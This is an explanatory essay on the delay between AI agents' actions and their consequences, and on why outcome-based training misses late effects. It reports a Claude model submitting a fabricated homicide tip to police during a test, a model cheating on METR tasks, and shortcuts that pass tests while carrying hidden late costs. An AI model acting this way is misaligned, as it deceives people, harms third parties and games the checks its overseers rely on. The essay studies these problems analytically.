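# Delay Between an AI Agent's Actions and Their Consequences

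## The time between an agent's action and its consequences

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools. A chatbot answers in text and a person must act on the answer, while an agent runs the code, sends the message or moves the money itself. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The model is connected to its tools by a harness, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes as the software that builds the model's context, calls the tools, tracks state and schedules checks. The model and harness work in a loop. The model writes a request to run a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model writes its next request, until one of them ends the run.

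Researchers have not settled on one definition of "agent". *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda to which more than 100 conference participants contributed, also requires the system to make plans, adapt over several uncertain steps, and work with little or no human oversight. This section uses Anthropic's broader definition. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents as systems that act, observe the effects of their actions and adapt to the feedback. That description fits a chess program or a coding agent that reruns a failing test, but it fits poorly when the effect arrives eight months after the agent has stopped running.

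### Actions, tasks and episodes

Anthropic's study treats each tool call, meaning each single request to an outside program, as one action. This makes counting easy, and the researchers could sample 998,481 of them. But many tool calls only read a file or look something up, and leave the world as it was. A narrower line comes from insurance mathematics. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) splits the state of the world into a part internal to the agent and an external part: financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, legal commitments, security permissions, production systems. An action a bears side effects if

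P(external state at t+1 | do(a)) ≠ P(external state at t+1 | do(nothing)),

where "do" means that the agent actually takes the step. In words, taking the action changes the odds of what happens outside, compared with taking no action. The definition also requires that the agent cannot undo the change by itself, at once and for free. Internal reasoning does not count, however long it runs.

The useful unit for questions of timing lies between these two. Here, an action is a tool call that changes something outside the agent, whether or not anyone can reverse the change.

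A long run may contain few actions that change anything outside the agent, as in a case that Wang and colleagues describe. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It renamed its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 steps over 22 minutes, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. The account still had the wrong name when the run ended.

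In training, an episode is one complete attempt at a task, a piece of work with a stated goal. The episode ends when the agent receives its reward, a number that scores the attempt. *AgentJet* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training agents, points out that an agent may call many tools and change external state in one episode before it receives any reward.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, defines the outcome of an attempt as the state of the environment when the attempt ends. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. This definition sensibly avoids relying on the agent's own report, but it leaves out anything that happens after the attempt ends. For example, a booking under a misspelt name could pass the check in March and fail at the airport in June.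 Below, "outcome" also includes such later consequences.

### How agents learn and how people check them

Outcome-based training rewards an agent for its results rather than the quality of its steps. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the simplest version. If τ is the full record of an attempt and R(τ) is its score, the last token the agent produces (a token is a word or fragment of a word) receives R(τ), and every earlier token receives zero.

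The score itself often comes from an automatic check. In *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which trains agents to write code, a set of unit tests kept apart from the agent judges each episode; a unit test is a small program that checks one piece of behaviour. With M tests, the reward can be the fraction that the agent's work passes:

r = (number of tests passed) / M.

The reward can also be all-or-nothing, with credit only for a fully correct attempt. An agent that passes seven tests out of ten earns 0.7 under the fractional rule and 0 under the strict one. The procedure then compares each reward with those of other attempts at the same task, so an attempt counts as good or bad relative to its group. Under either rule, the tests check the state of the work when the agent finishes. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes finer-grained rewards for individual tool calls, likewise describes the outcome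 reward as usually available to the trainer only once the attempt is complete.

Human review is a person's judgement of what an agent is about to do, is doing or has done. The Singapore Consensus lists several forms of it, including approval before an action, monitoring during the work, and review of many actions in a batch afterwards. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user to approve each action by default. In Anthropic's data, users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. A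 person who approves or interrupts such an agent is therefore deciding within seconds or minutes of the action.

### Four moments and three intervals

After an agent acts, three further moments matter. At some point the outcome becomes observable: there is now something in the world that a person or a monitoring program could see if they looked. Later, perhaps, someone notices it and traces it back to the action. Later still, someone repairs the damage or changes the agent's behaviour. Call the four moments t0 (action), t1 (outcome observable), t2 (outcome noticed and traced) and t3 (outcome corrected). Between them lie three intervals:

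- Consequence delay, t1 − t0, is the time from an action to the first moment at which anyone could observe its outcome.
- Detection delay, t2 − t1, is the time from that moment until someone notices the outcome and traces it to the action.
- Correction time, t3 − t2, is the time from noticing to repairing the outcome or changing the agent's behaviour.

Separating the two delays is useful because they respond to different measures. A company can shorten the detection delay by hiring more analysts or installing better alarms, but this does not shorten the consequence delay, because there is no outcome to detect before t1. Detection includes tracing the outcome to the agent's action, because an accountant who sees that money is missing but doesn't know that an agent's action caused the loss would not know to change the agent.

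In an invented example, a firm runs a program that copies its sales records to a partner every night. One day the export fails, and on 2 March an engineer asks an agent to repair it. The agent reads the error log and finds that the program can no longer log in to the cloud service where the records are stored. It creates a new access key (a pair of codes that a program uses to identify itself) with no expiry date, puts the key into the program's settings and reruns the export. The records arrive, and the whole job takes four minutes.

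On 2 November an outsider who has come across a copy of the settings file uses the key to download customer records. The download is visible in the access log from that day. On 23 November an engineer notices the strange entries and works out where the key came from. By 25 November the team has revoked the key.

| Moment | Date | Time since the previous moment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent creates the key | 2 March | |
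| An outsider abuses the key | 2 November | 245 days (consequence delay) |
| An engineer notices and traces the abuse | 23 November | 21 days (detection delay) |
| The team revokes the key | 25 November | 2 days (correction time) |

The consequence delay makes up 91% of the 268 days between action and correction, the detection delay 8%, and the correction time less than 1%. The consequence delay is about 88,000 times as long as the four minutes the agent spent on the task. A short interval on this timeline can still be important. If the firm had noticed the abuse twice as fast, it would have cut the total by only ten and a half days, or 4%, but it would have removed nearly half of the 23 days during which the outsider had the key and could use it.

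The story involves familiar security problems. According to *securing access keys*, a documentation page for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, long-term keys stay valid until someone revokes them by hand, whereas temporary credentials expire. Exposed long-term credentials are also the most common way attackers get in, among the incidents that AWS's response team sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) uses the term "authority persistence" for the general condition in which credentials or permissions remain in force after the interaction that required them.

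Security firms already publish a figure close to the detection delay, called dwell time, which is how long an intruder remains in a network undetected. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports a global median of 14 days for the breaches the firm investigated in 2025, up from 11 days in the previous edition. Dwell time is measured from when the intruder gets in, so in the example it would start on 2 November and exclude the eight months before.

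### One action, many delays

The date of 2 November depends on which effect of creating the key is counted. A consequence delay is the time between an action and one of its effects, and most actions have several effects. The new key appeared in the firm's list of access keys within seconds, and anyone who checked the list on the afternoon of 2 March would have seen that it had no expiry date. Creating the key also restored the export within minutes and let in an outsider after eight months. A year after that, some of the customers may face fraud that uses their records.

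So the delay of an action is a distribution. It can be written as a function F(t), the share of the action's effects that anyone could have observed by time t. If the four effects above count equally, F is one half after four minutes and three quarters after 245 days. If they are weighted by the money they cost the firm and its customers, F stays near zero until November. A person who inspects the repair on 2 March would be reassured by the equal count, even though almost none of the cost could be observed yet.

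The same is true of a kind of action. If agents create a hundred such keys, outsiders may abuse one within a week and another after three years, and most may never cause any trouble. Any single figure for "the delay of creating a key" summarizes that spread, and a median can look harmless even when the worst cases come much later than the median.

Some effects also lack a clear first date. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, that harm from agents on long tasks may be delayed and hard to attribute, and they give gradual financial loss as an example. A pricing error that costs a shop a few dollars a day is in the books from the first day, but for weeks it is indistinguishable from ordinary variation in sales. The sensible choice for t1 is then the day the accumulated loss first stands out from that variation, which depends on how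 much sales normally vary.

### The effects that nobody observes

Measurements of consequence delays are biased toward short delays, because they can only include cases in which someone has already observed a consequence. Suppose that agents take 100 harmful actions on the same day. Forty have a visible effect after one week, thirty after six months and twenty after three years, and the last ten have effects that nobody ever connects with an agent. The median delay over all 100 actions is six months. A researcher who collects the known cases at the end of the first year finds 70 of them, with a median delay of one week.

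Long delays also make tracing harder, because companies delete logs, staff move on and other people change the same system. A late effect is therefore more likely to be recorded as an accident with no known cause. Agents are also new, and one first deployed in 2025 cannot yet have produced a recorded delay of three years. For serious harm, the records should therefore lean towards short delays, although there is some bias in the other direction because people fix small, quick mistakes without recording them.

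Medical researchers face this problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They list every patient at the start, follow them all for a fixed time, and record each survivor's time of death as unknown but later than the end of the study. Researchers could study agents the same way if they had a complete list of actions, though they would still miss effects that nobody traces. They could not start from a collection of incident reports, because it would leave out actions whose harm has not yet appeared.

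### The claim

People mostly describe the reach of an agent's work by task duration, meaning either how long the agent runs or how long a skilled person would need for the same job. This section examines the claim that, for safety, the delay before an action's consequences can matter more than the length of the task. In the access key example, the repair was a small job by either measure, but a reward at the end of the episode or an engineer's review that afternoon would have come about eight months before the abuse.

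The claim is only about what can happen. It would lose most of its interest if long delays occurred mainly in long tasks, because task duration would then already capture them. The same would be true if the signs available on the first day predicted the late outcomes well enough that nobody needed to wait for them.

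## Why task length says little about consequence delay

The best-known measure of how long a task an AI agent can handle is the 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to complete tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. METR wanted a measure in human terms because few people can translate a benchmark score into an amount of useful work.

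### METR's time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks in its suite, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the rest of the method. The agent makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. Such a curve has the form

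P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of eight hours should succeed about 80% of the time on two-hour tasks.

This number measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. Zhu and Cai also treat human completion time as a proxy for complexity, and distinguish it from the time an agent can safely run unattended. Adding more separate problems does not make a task longer. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work.

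Measured time horizons rose quickly in 2026 and became less certain. In January the longest was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an explanatory page. The same page gives METR's June results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

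METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come from the news site The Information, as reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

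The estimated doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

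For questions of delay, METR's choice of tasks matters more than these statistical problems. METR designed the tasks to be self-contained and gave them success criteria that a program can check. METR (2026) noted in March that the tasks take humans from one second to over 20 hours. But the consequence delay is close to zero for all of them, since the program can score the work as soon as it is finished. No amount of data from such a suite could show whether long tasks have late consequences, because the delay hardly varies.

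The November update includes some tasks that need human judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But staff can judge such work soon after it is finished. The same article, summarizing MIT Technology Review, says reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Rapid growth in the time horizon is therefore weak evidence that models are getting better at work whose results arrive late.

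### Effective horizon length

An older use of the word "horizon" comes closer to consequence delay. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote a long draft report on how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. Part of the answer depended on what Cotra called the effective horizon length: roughly, how much experience a model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. In simplified form,

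training computation = F × H × K·P^α.

F is the computation the model uses per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters, or adjustable numbers. A model of that size needs K·P^α training samples, where K and α are constants. H is the effective horizon length, the seconds of experience in each sample, so doubling H doubles the training computation.

H is tiny for a model that learns to predict the next word, because each prediction can be scored immediately. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later post from the research group Epoch, compares balancing a pole on one hand, which gives feedback in less than a second, with running a company, where feedback may take months or years. The values of H for these two tasks could therefore differ by up to eight orders of magnitude.

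H still differs from consequence delay because it measures experience, not calendar time. Suppose a company is comparing two versions of the agent that repaired a data export by creating a permanent access key. It wants to know which version causes fewer breaches, and the true rates are 1% and 2% of repairs. A standard sample-size calculation gives about 2,300 repairs with each version. At four minutes each, the repairs would take roughly 300 hours of experience, which a hundred agents running at once could supply in an afternoon. The company would then wait about eight months to see the breaches. H includes the extra repairs needed because breaches are rare, but not the eight-month wait.

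The Epoch post tentatively concludes that forecasters cannot use H in practice to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. One way to find H for a task is to train many models and fit the formula to the results, but this takes careful and expensive experiments, and the post argues that even world-class teams have probably got many of the exponents wrong. The alternative is to estimate H from the length of the task's feedback loops, which probably gives too high a figure. A person learning to run a company, for example, learns a lot from much shorter loops, such as a customer complaint or a budget that does not add up. Nobody knows how to break such a task into its shorter parts or how much weight to give each. Developers can also do most of the training on easier or related tasks, so they need less experience of the slow one.

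This criticism also weakens the case for worrying about consequence delay. An engineer can learn from a security guide that permanent keys are dangerous, without experiencing a breach, and a model can learn it from the same guide. But someone had to see the breaches before anyone could write the guide, and a new kind of action may not have any late outcomes to write about yet.

### Task length against delay

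Both long and short tasks can have early or late effects. In the table below, task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the task, and delay is the time from the last action described to its main effect.

| | Effect observable within minutes | Effect observable after months or years |
|---|---|---|
| Task of minutes | The agent restarts a web server. The site comes back, or it does not. | The agent turns off automatic renewal of a firm's domain name, the address of its website. The registration lapses eleven months later, and the site and email stop working. |
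| Task of weeks | The agent writes a long proof and submits it to a proof checker, a program that verifies every step. The checker accepts or rejects it. | The agent builds a program that decides who gets a loan, and switches it on. Borrowers default over the following years. |

The proof is a longer task than the one involving the domain name, but it needs a shorter wait. It might take a mathematician weeks, which would make it one of the hardest tasks by METR's measure, yet the checker determines almost immediately whether it is valid. The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement the agent wrote in formal language, so a person must still read that statement and decide whether it means what they intended, which they can do the same day.

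An agent can turn off a domain name's automatic renewal by changing one line in a settings file. Suppose a manager asked the agent to stop automatic payments for services the firm no longer uses, and the agent mistakenly included a domain name the firm still needs. A reviewer who checked that afternoon would find the website working and a smaller bill ahead. The reviewer could also read the setting, and the company that sold the domain name will probably send reminders, so the firm has a fair chance of preventing an outage, but it cannot observe one until the registration lapses.

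Progress in AI also affects the two measures differently. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year. A more capable model might see the problem with the domain name and leave the setting alone, but if it turns off renewal, the registration still lapses on the same day.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

An agent's action can have consequences soon after it happens, even if no one discovers the action for a long time. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One page described the murder and had a form for people with information.

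According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's account, Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website gave no description of the killer.

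Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company said that this and the other cases in the report had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity test incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year.

Filling in such a form takes a person a minute or two. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the tip entered the police records at about 11:30 that night, and Anthropic found it in its own test logs 72 days later, on 28 September. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not passed on for investigation. The police called the delay in detecting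 and reporting it "unacceptable".

Those 72 days were detection delay, because the effect was immediate. A false statement was in the police records from the first night, and Anthropic's logs held a copy. Someone at Anthropic could have found it by reading the logs the next morning, whereas for eight months the access key led to no break-in that anyone could have found. Better monitoring is the right remedy for a delay like this one, and Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

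The tip could also have had later effects. If a detective had taken it seriously, the police might have spent weeks looking for a witness who did not exist, and that wasted work would have had its own consequence delay.

### Whether longer tasks have later effects

Task length and delay could still plausibly be correlated. A longer task usually involves more actions and more systems, so it has more chances to cause something that surfaces late. Long tasks also tend to produce things that people keep using, such as software, whose hidden defects can take months to show. If the correlation is strong, a firm can just watch its longest tasks most closely.

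Some simple arithmetic shows how far this objection reaches. Suppose that each action has a probability p of causing an effect that appears more than six months later, independently of the others. A task with n actions then has at least one late effect with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose each action independently has a probability p = 0.5% of causing a late effect. A short task with two actions then has a 1% chance of at least one late effect, and a long task with 200 actions has a 63% chance. So the objection is right, at least under these assumptions, that a single long task is more likely to have a late effect than a single short one.

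Suppose the firm's agents complete 10,000 of the short tasks and 20 of the long ones in a month. The short tasks contain 20,000 actions and cause about 100 late effects. The long tasks contain 4,000 actions and cause about 20. A firm that reviewed only its long tasks would miss five sixths of the late effects, even though each long task is far riskier than each short one. This mix of tasks is invented. Short pieces of work do seem to be much more common, judging by the short turns in Anthropic's data on Claude Code, although one task can take several turns.

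The calculation also favors the objection by assuming that long tasks contain many actions and that every action carries the same risk. The agent that renamed its chat account "Alex Turner" took 98 steps but changed only two things outside itself. The kind of action may also matter more than the number, since a single permanent key probably carries more risk of late harm than a hundred edits to a draft.

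Zhu and Cai treat an agent's authority, the persistence of its goals and permissions, and the directness of its effects on the world as three independent dimensions. They note that a short call to another program can affect a live bank or hospital, so short tasks can have serious effects. But they use the dimensions to classify systems and did not measure how they vary together, so their work doesn't show how often this happens.

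To find out whether task length and delay are correlated, researchers could follow a random sample of actions from complete logs. For each action, they would record how long the agent ran on the task, estimate how long a skilled person would need, and check for effects after, say, a day, a month, six months and two years. They would have to record when each effect first became observable separately from when someone noticed it. Otherwise they would wrongly record a consequence delay of 72 days for the false police tip.

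The sample would have to be large. If 0.5% of actions have late effects, a sample of 10,000 actions would include about 50 that do. If half the sample came from short tasks and half from long ones, that would be enough to detect a threefold difference in the rate of late effects, but not a 30% difference.

The most informative test would compare actions of the same kind. If keys that agents create during week-long tasks tend to take longer to cause trouble than keys they create during four-minute tasks, then task length helps predict delay even when the kind of action is known. If not, any overall correlation probably arises because long tasks contain more actions, or more of the slow-acting kinds, and a firm would learn more by looking at the actions themselves. But if nearly all the harmful late effects came from a small number of long tasks, task length would be a good enough guide, and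 a separate measure of delay would add little.

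## What outcome-based training misses when effects come late

Late effects, such as the abuse of the permanent access key eight months after the agent created it, weaken outcome-based training in three ways that need different remedies. The reward may leave out the effect, nobody may be able to tell which action caused it, or feedback may come too rarely to keep up with a changing agent.

### Effects after the end of the episode

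Reinforcement learning tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of an agent's future rewards. Write r₁ for the reward one step after an action, r₂ for the reward after two steps, and so on. The full return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with the return when the episode stops after T steps:

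G_T = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_T.

Subtracting the truncated return from the full return leaves the missing tail:

G − G_T = γ^T·r_(T+1) + γ^(T+1)·r_(T+2) + …

A trainer who uses G_T gives the tail zero weight, however large it is. A breach that costs a million dollars the day after the episode ends has no effect on the reward.

*EPO* (2025) and *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) both train language-model agents on multi-turn tasks. They set every reward except the last to zero and set the discount factor γ to 1. With γ at 1, the final reward counts in full even for the first action, but the sum of rewards still stops at the end of the episode.

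Suppose an agent can do a coding task in two ways. A shortcut passes every test and earns 1, but it has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 50 after 90 days. Careful work earns only 0.8, perhaps because the agent runs out of time on some tests, and it has no late cost. The true expected values are

shortcut: 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.5
careful work: 0.8.

The trainer sees a reward of 1 for the shortcut and 0.8 for careful work, so training favours the shortcut. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, gives the formula that GRPO, a widely used training method, applies here. The trainer subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward and credits the difference to every token in that attempt. If a group of eight contains four attempts of each kind, the average is 0.9, so every token of a shortcut attempt gets +0.1 and every token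 of a careful attempt gets −0.1. The update makes the shortcut more likely, the next group probably contains more of it, and the agent eventually rarely works carefully. Each task then costs the firm 2.3 more than it should.

Taking the shortcut would be a mistake even if the risk were well below 5%. It gains only 0.2 at test time, so a 0.4% chance of losing 50 cancels the gain.

The example assumes that the tests cannot reveal the weakness and that the agent tries the shortcut. A model that has read about the danger might rarely try it, but each time it did, the update would make it more likely to do so again.

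"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" (Pardo et al.) shows how agents can learn to exploit the end of an episode. In one example, an agent starts in a safe state and can jump once for a reward of 1, but it lands in a trap that gives a penalty of 1 at every later step. An agent that knows how much time is left learns to wait and jump at the last moment. In another, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for distance learns to throw itself forward as time runs out, though it would fall over if the simulation continued. These agents needed to know how much time was left because a badly timed jump would have lowered their reward within the episode. The coding agent doesn't need this information because the loss after 90 days never falls within any episode.

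There is a partial fix, which is to estimate the tail and add it. If V is a learned estimate of the future return from the state in which the episode stops, the trainer uses

G_T + γ^T·V(final state).

With this correction, the one-legged robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps and then hopped for at least a million. The estimate worked because the state at the end of one episode resembles states in the middle of others, so the training data contained examples of what usually happens next. But none of the coding agent's training episodes includes day 90, so an estimate learned from them would miss the harm the shortcut causes.

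Training software may not use any estimate of the reward that comes after an episode ends. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes a library for this part of training, distinguishes episodes that were cut short from those that ended naturally. The library accepts an estimate of future value for an episode cut short, but assumes that no reward follows a natural ending. A coding agent declaring its task finished would normally count as a natural ending. To include the late loss, the developer would need information from outside the episode, such as a proxy or the real outcome.

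### Tracing a late effect to an action

Suppose the firm waits 90 days and adds any loss to the agent's record. It must then work out which action caused the loss. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes temporal credit assignment as learning from limited experience how much an action influences an outcome. According to the survey, delayed feedback makes this hard because it gives little information about causes, and good luck can be mistaken for a good decision.

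Discounting, the usual way to limit the problem, gives an outcome less weight the further it lies from the action, on the assumption that actions closer to an outcome matter more to it. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value, and rewards much further away hardly count.

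The table shows how discounting affects the shortcut's value if one step lasts an hour, so 90 days is 2,160 steps. Careful work is worth 0.8 in every row.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a loss after 90 days | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 hours (4 days) | less than one billionth | 1.00 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 hours (42 days) | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 hours (417 days) | 0.81 | −1.01 |
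| 1 | unlimited | 1 | −1.50 |

With γ = 0.99, the agent would still prefer the shortcut, even though the firm had recorded every loss. With γ = 0.999, it would narrowly prefer careful work.

Choosing a γ close to 1 lengthens the horizon but also adds noise, because the sum then includes the effects of everything else that happened in those 90 days. Suppose that an action lowers the firm's results by 1 on average, and that each of N other actions raises or lowers them by about 1 at random. The random movements partly cancel, so their total is typically about √N. For the average effect to be twice the size of the remaining noise, the firm needs to average over about 4N cases, which is 40 cases if there are 10 other actions and 4,000 if there are 1,000.

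The same thing happens inside a single training episode. For each token, the training procedure computes a direction in which to adjust the model, then multiplies the sum of these directions by the reward. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Optimal Token Baseline* that the variance of this sum grows with the length of the attempt, as in a random walk, and that a single final reward then scales the noise at every step. In their experiments, models often learned well for hundreds of training steps and then suddenly got much worse.

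*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives that variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns if the turns contribute about equally and are nearly uncorrelated. Noise, the square root of variance, would then be about ten times as large for an episode of 100 turns as for a single turn. The increase itself is better established than its size, and Zhang warns that no such multiplier holds in general, because the variance also depends on how the turns are correlated and on what the trainer subtracts from the reward.

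More data does not always solve the problem. Zhang proves that a record of what an agent saw, what it did and how things turned out may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. For example, if an agent restarts a server exactly when the server has a hidden fault, and everything always turns out well, the record fits two explanations. Perhaps the restarts prevented failures and would have been harmless at other times. Or perhaps the faulty server would have recovered anyway, and a restart at any other time would have caused a failure.

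One way to test whether the agent's action caused the result is to restore the server to its earlier state and try the other action. A developer can often do that in a simulation, but nobody can restore a company, its customers and its attackers to their state of 90 days ago. Without a rerun, the firm has to assume that nothing hidden influenced both the agent's choice and the result, and it needs some cases in which the agent chose differently in the same situation.

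### Delay inside the episode

Most recent research on long tasks deals with delay between an action and the end of the episode. The difficulty is real even there. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, analyse a task with n intermediate points, each of which the agent reaches with probability p once it has reached the points before it. With a single final reward, the ratio of signal to noise in the update shrinks in proportion to

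p^(n/2).

If p is 0.9, the factor is 0.59 for 10 points and 0.005 for 100. The number of attempts needed grows with the square of the noise, so the longer task needs about 13,000 times as many attempts for an equally clear update.

The same researchers trained a small language model on artificial mathematics problems of different lengths. On the shortest problems, which had 8 steps, a final reward alone raised the success rate from 13% to 68%. Partial credit for each segment of the work gave no advantage there, reaching 65%. On problems with 16 steps, the final reward raised the rate only from 6% to 8%, while partial credit raised it to 42%. With 24 steps, the rate was 9% with the final reward and 19% with partial credit.

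Other researchers describe the weakness in terms of information. If an episode ends in success or failure, its reward contains at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, applies this to one of the company's experiments, in which 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems could supply only about 320,000 bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, which at one bit each is about two thirds of a megabyte.

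*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares outcome-based training with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Pretraining provides perhaps 3 bits of information per token for most of its duration, while an agent on a long task may produce a million tokens before it receives one bit. The essay also notes that an episode provides a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. By the standard formula, an event with a 5% chance provides 0.29 bits on average, and one with a 1% chance provides 0.08. Reports of rare late failures would therefore provide little information per case, even if they arrived without delay.

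But outcome-based training works far better than this arithmetic suggests. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that it can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps. The essay's explanation is that most of the information in pretraining has little to do with success at a given task, while the few bits in a reward are all about success. Those bits are enough if the model already behaves almost as the developer wants.

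That seems a good answer to the worry about quantity, but it makes the problem of late effects worse. The explanation assumes that the reward measures what the developer cares about, as the essay says in a footnote. When the reward omits a loss that occurs after 90 days, the agent learns the shortcut just as efficiently from the same few bits.

Better algorithms are also reducing the delay problem inside the episode:

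- *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes going back over each step once the result is known, to judge how much it contributed.
- *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole episode with credit for single steps, in proportions that vary from one decision to the next.
- Li and colleagues changed what the trainer subtracts from the reward at each token. With groups of 4 attempts, their method matched the results of groups of 32, and it used over 65% fewer tokens.
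- *h1* (2025) starts with short tasks and lengthens them gradually. In a simplified model, the paper proves that this needs exponentially fewer samples than training on the long task from the start.

None of these methods can see beyond the end of the episode. The method of Fu and colleagues shows why. If φ measures the progress that the agent has made, each segment earns the increase in φ during that segment, and the credits add up to

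(φ₁ − φ₀) + (φ₂ − φ₁) + … + (φ_T − φ_(T−1)) = φ_T − φ₀.

Everything between the start and the end cancels out, so the total depends only on how far the agent had got when the episode ended. In the shortcut example, an algorithm can divide the reward of 1 among the agent's steps in any way, but the shortcut still earns a total of 1 and careful work still earns 0.8, so a better algorithm will just learn the shortcut sooner.

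A developer could redefine the episode to last 90 days so that it includes the loss. The methods above would then apply, but every episode would take 90 days.

### Four rounds of learning a year

If each round of training has to wait 90 days for its outcomes, only about four successive rounds fit in a year. Running more agents at once increases the data per round but not the number of rounds. At 90 days per step, ten steps would take about two and a half years, and the 10,400 steps used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero would take over 2,500 years.

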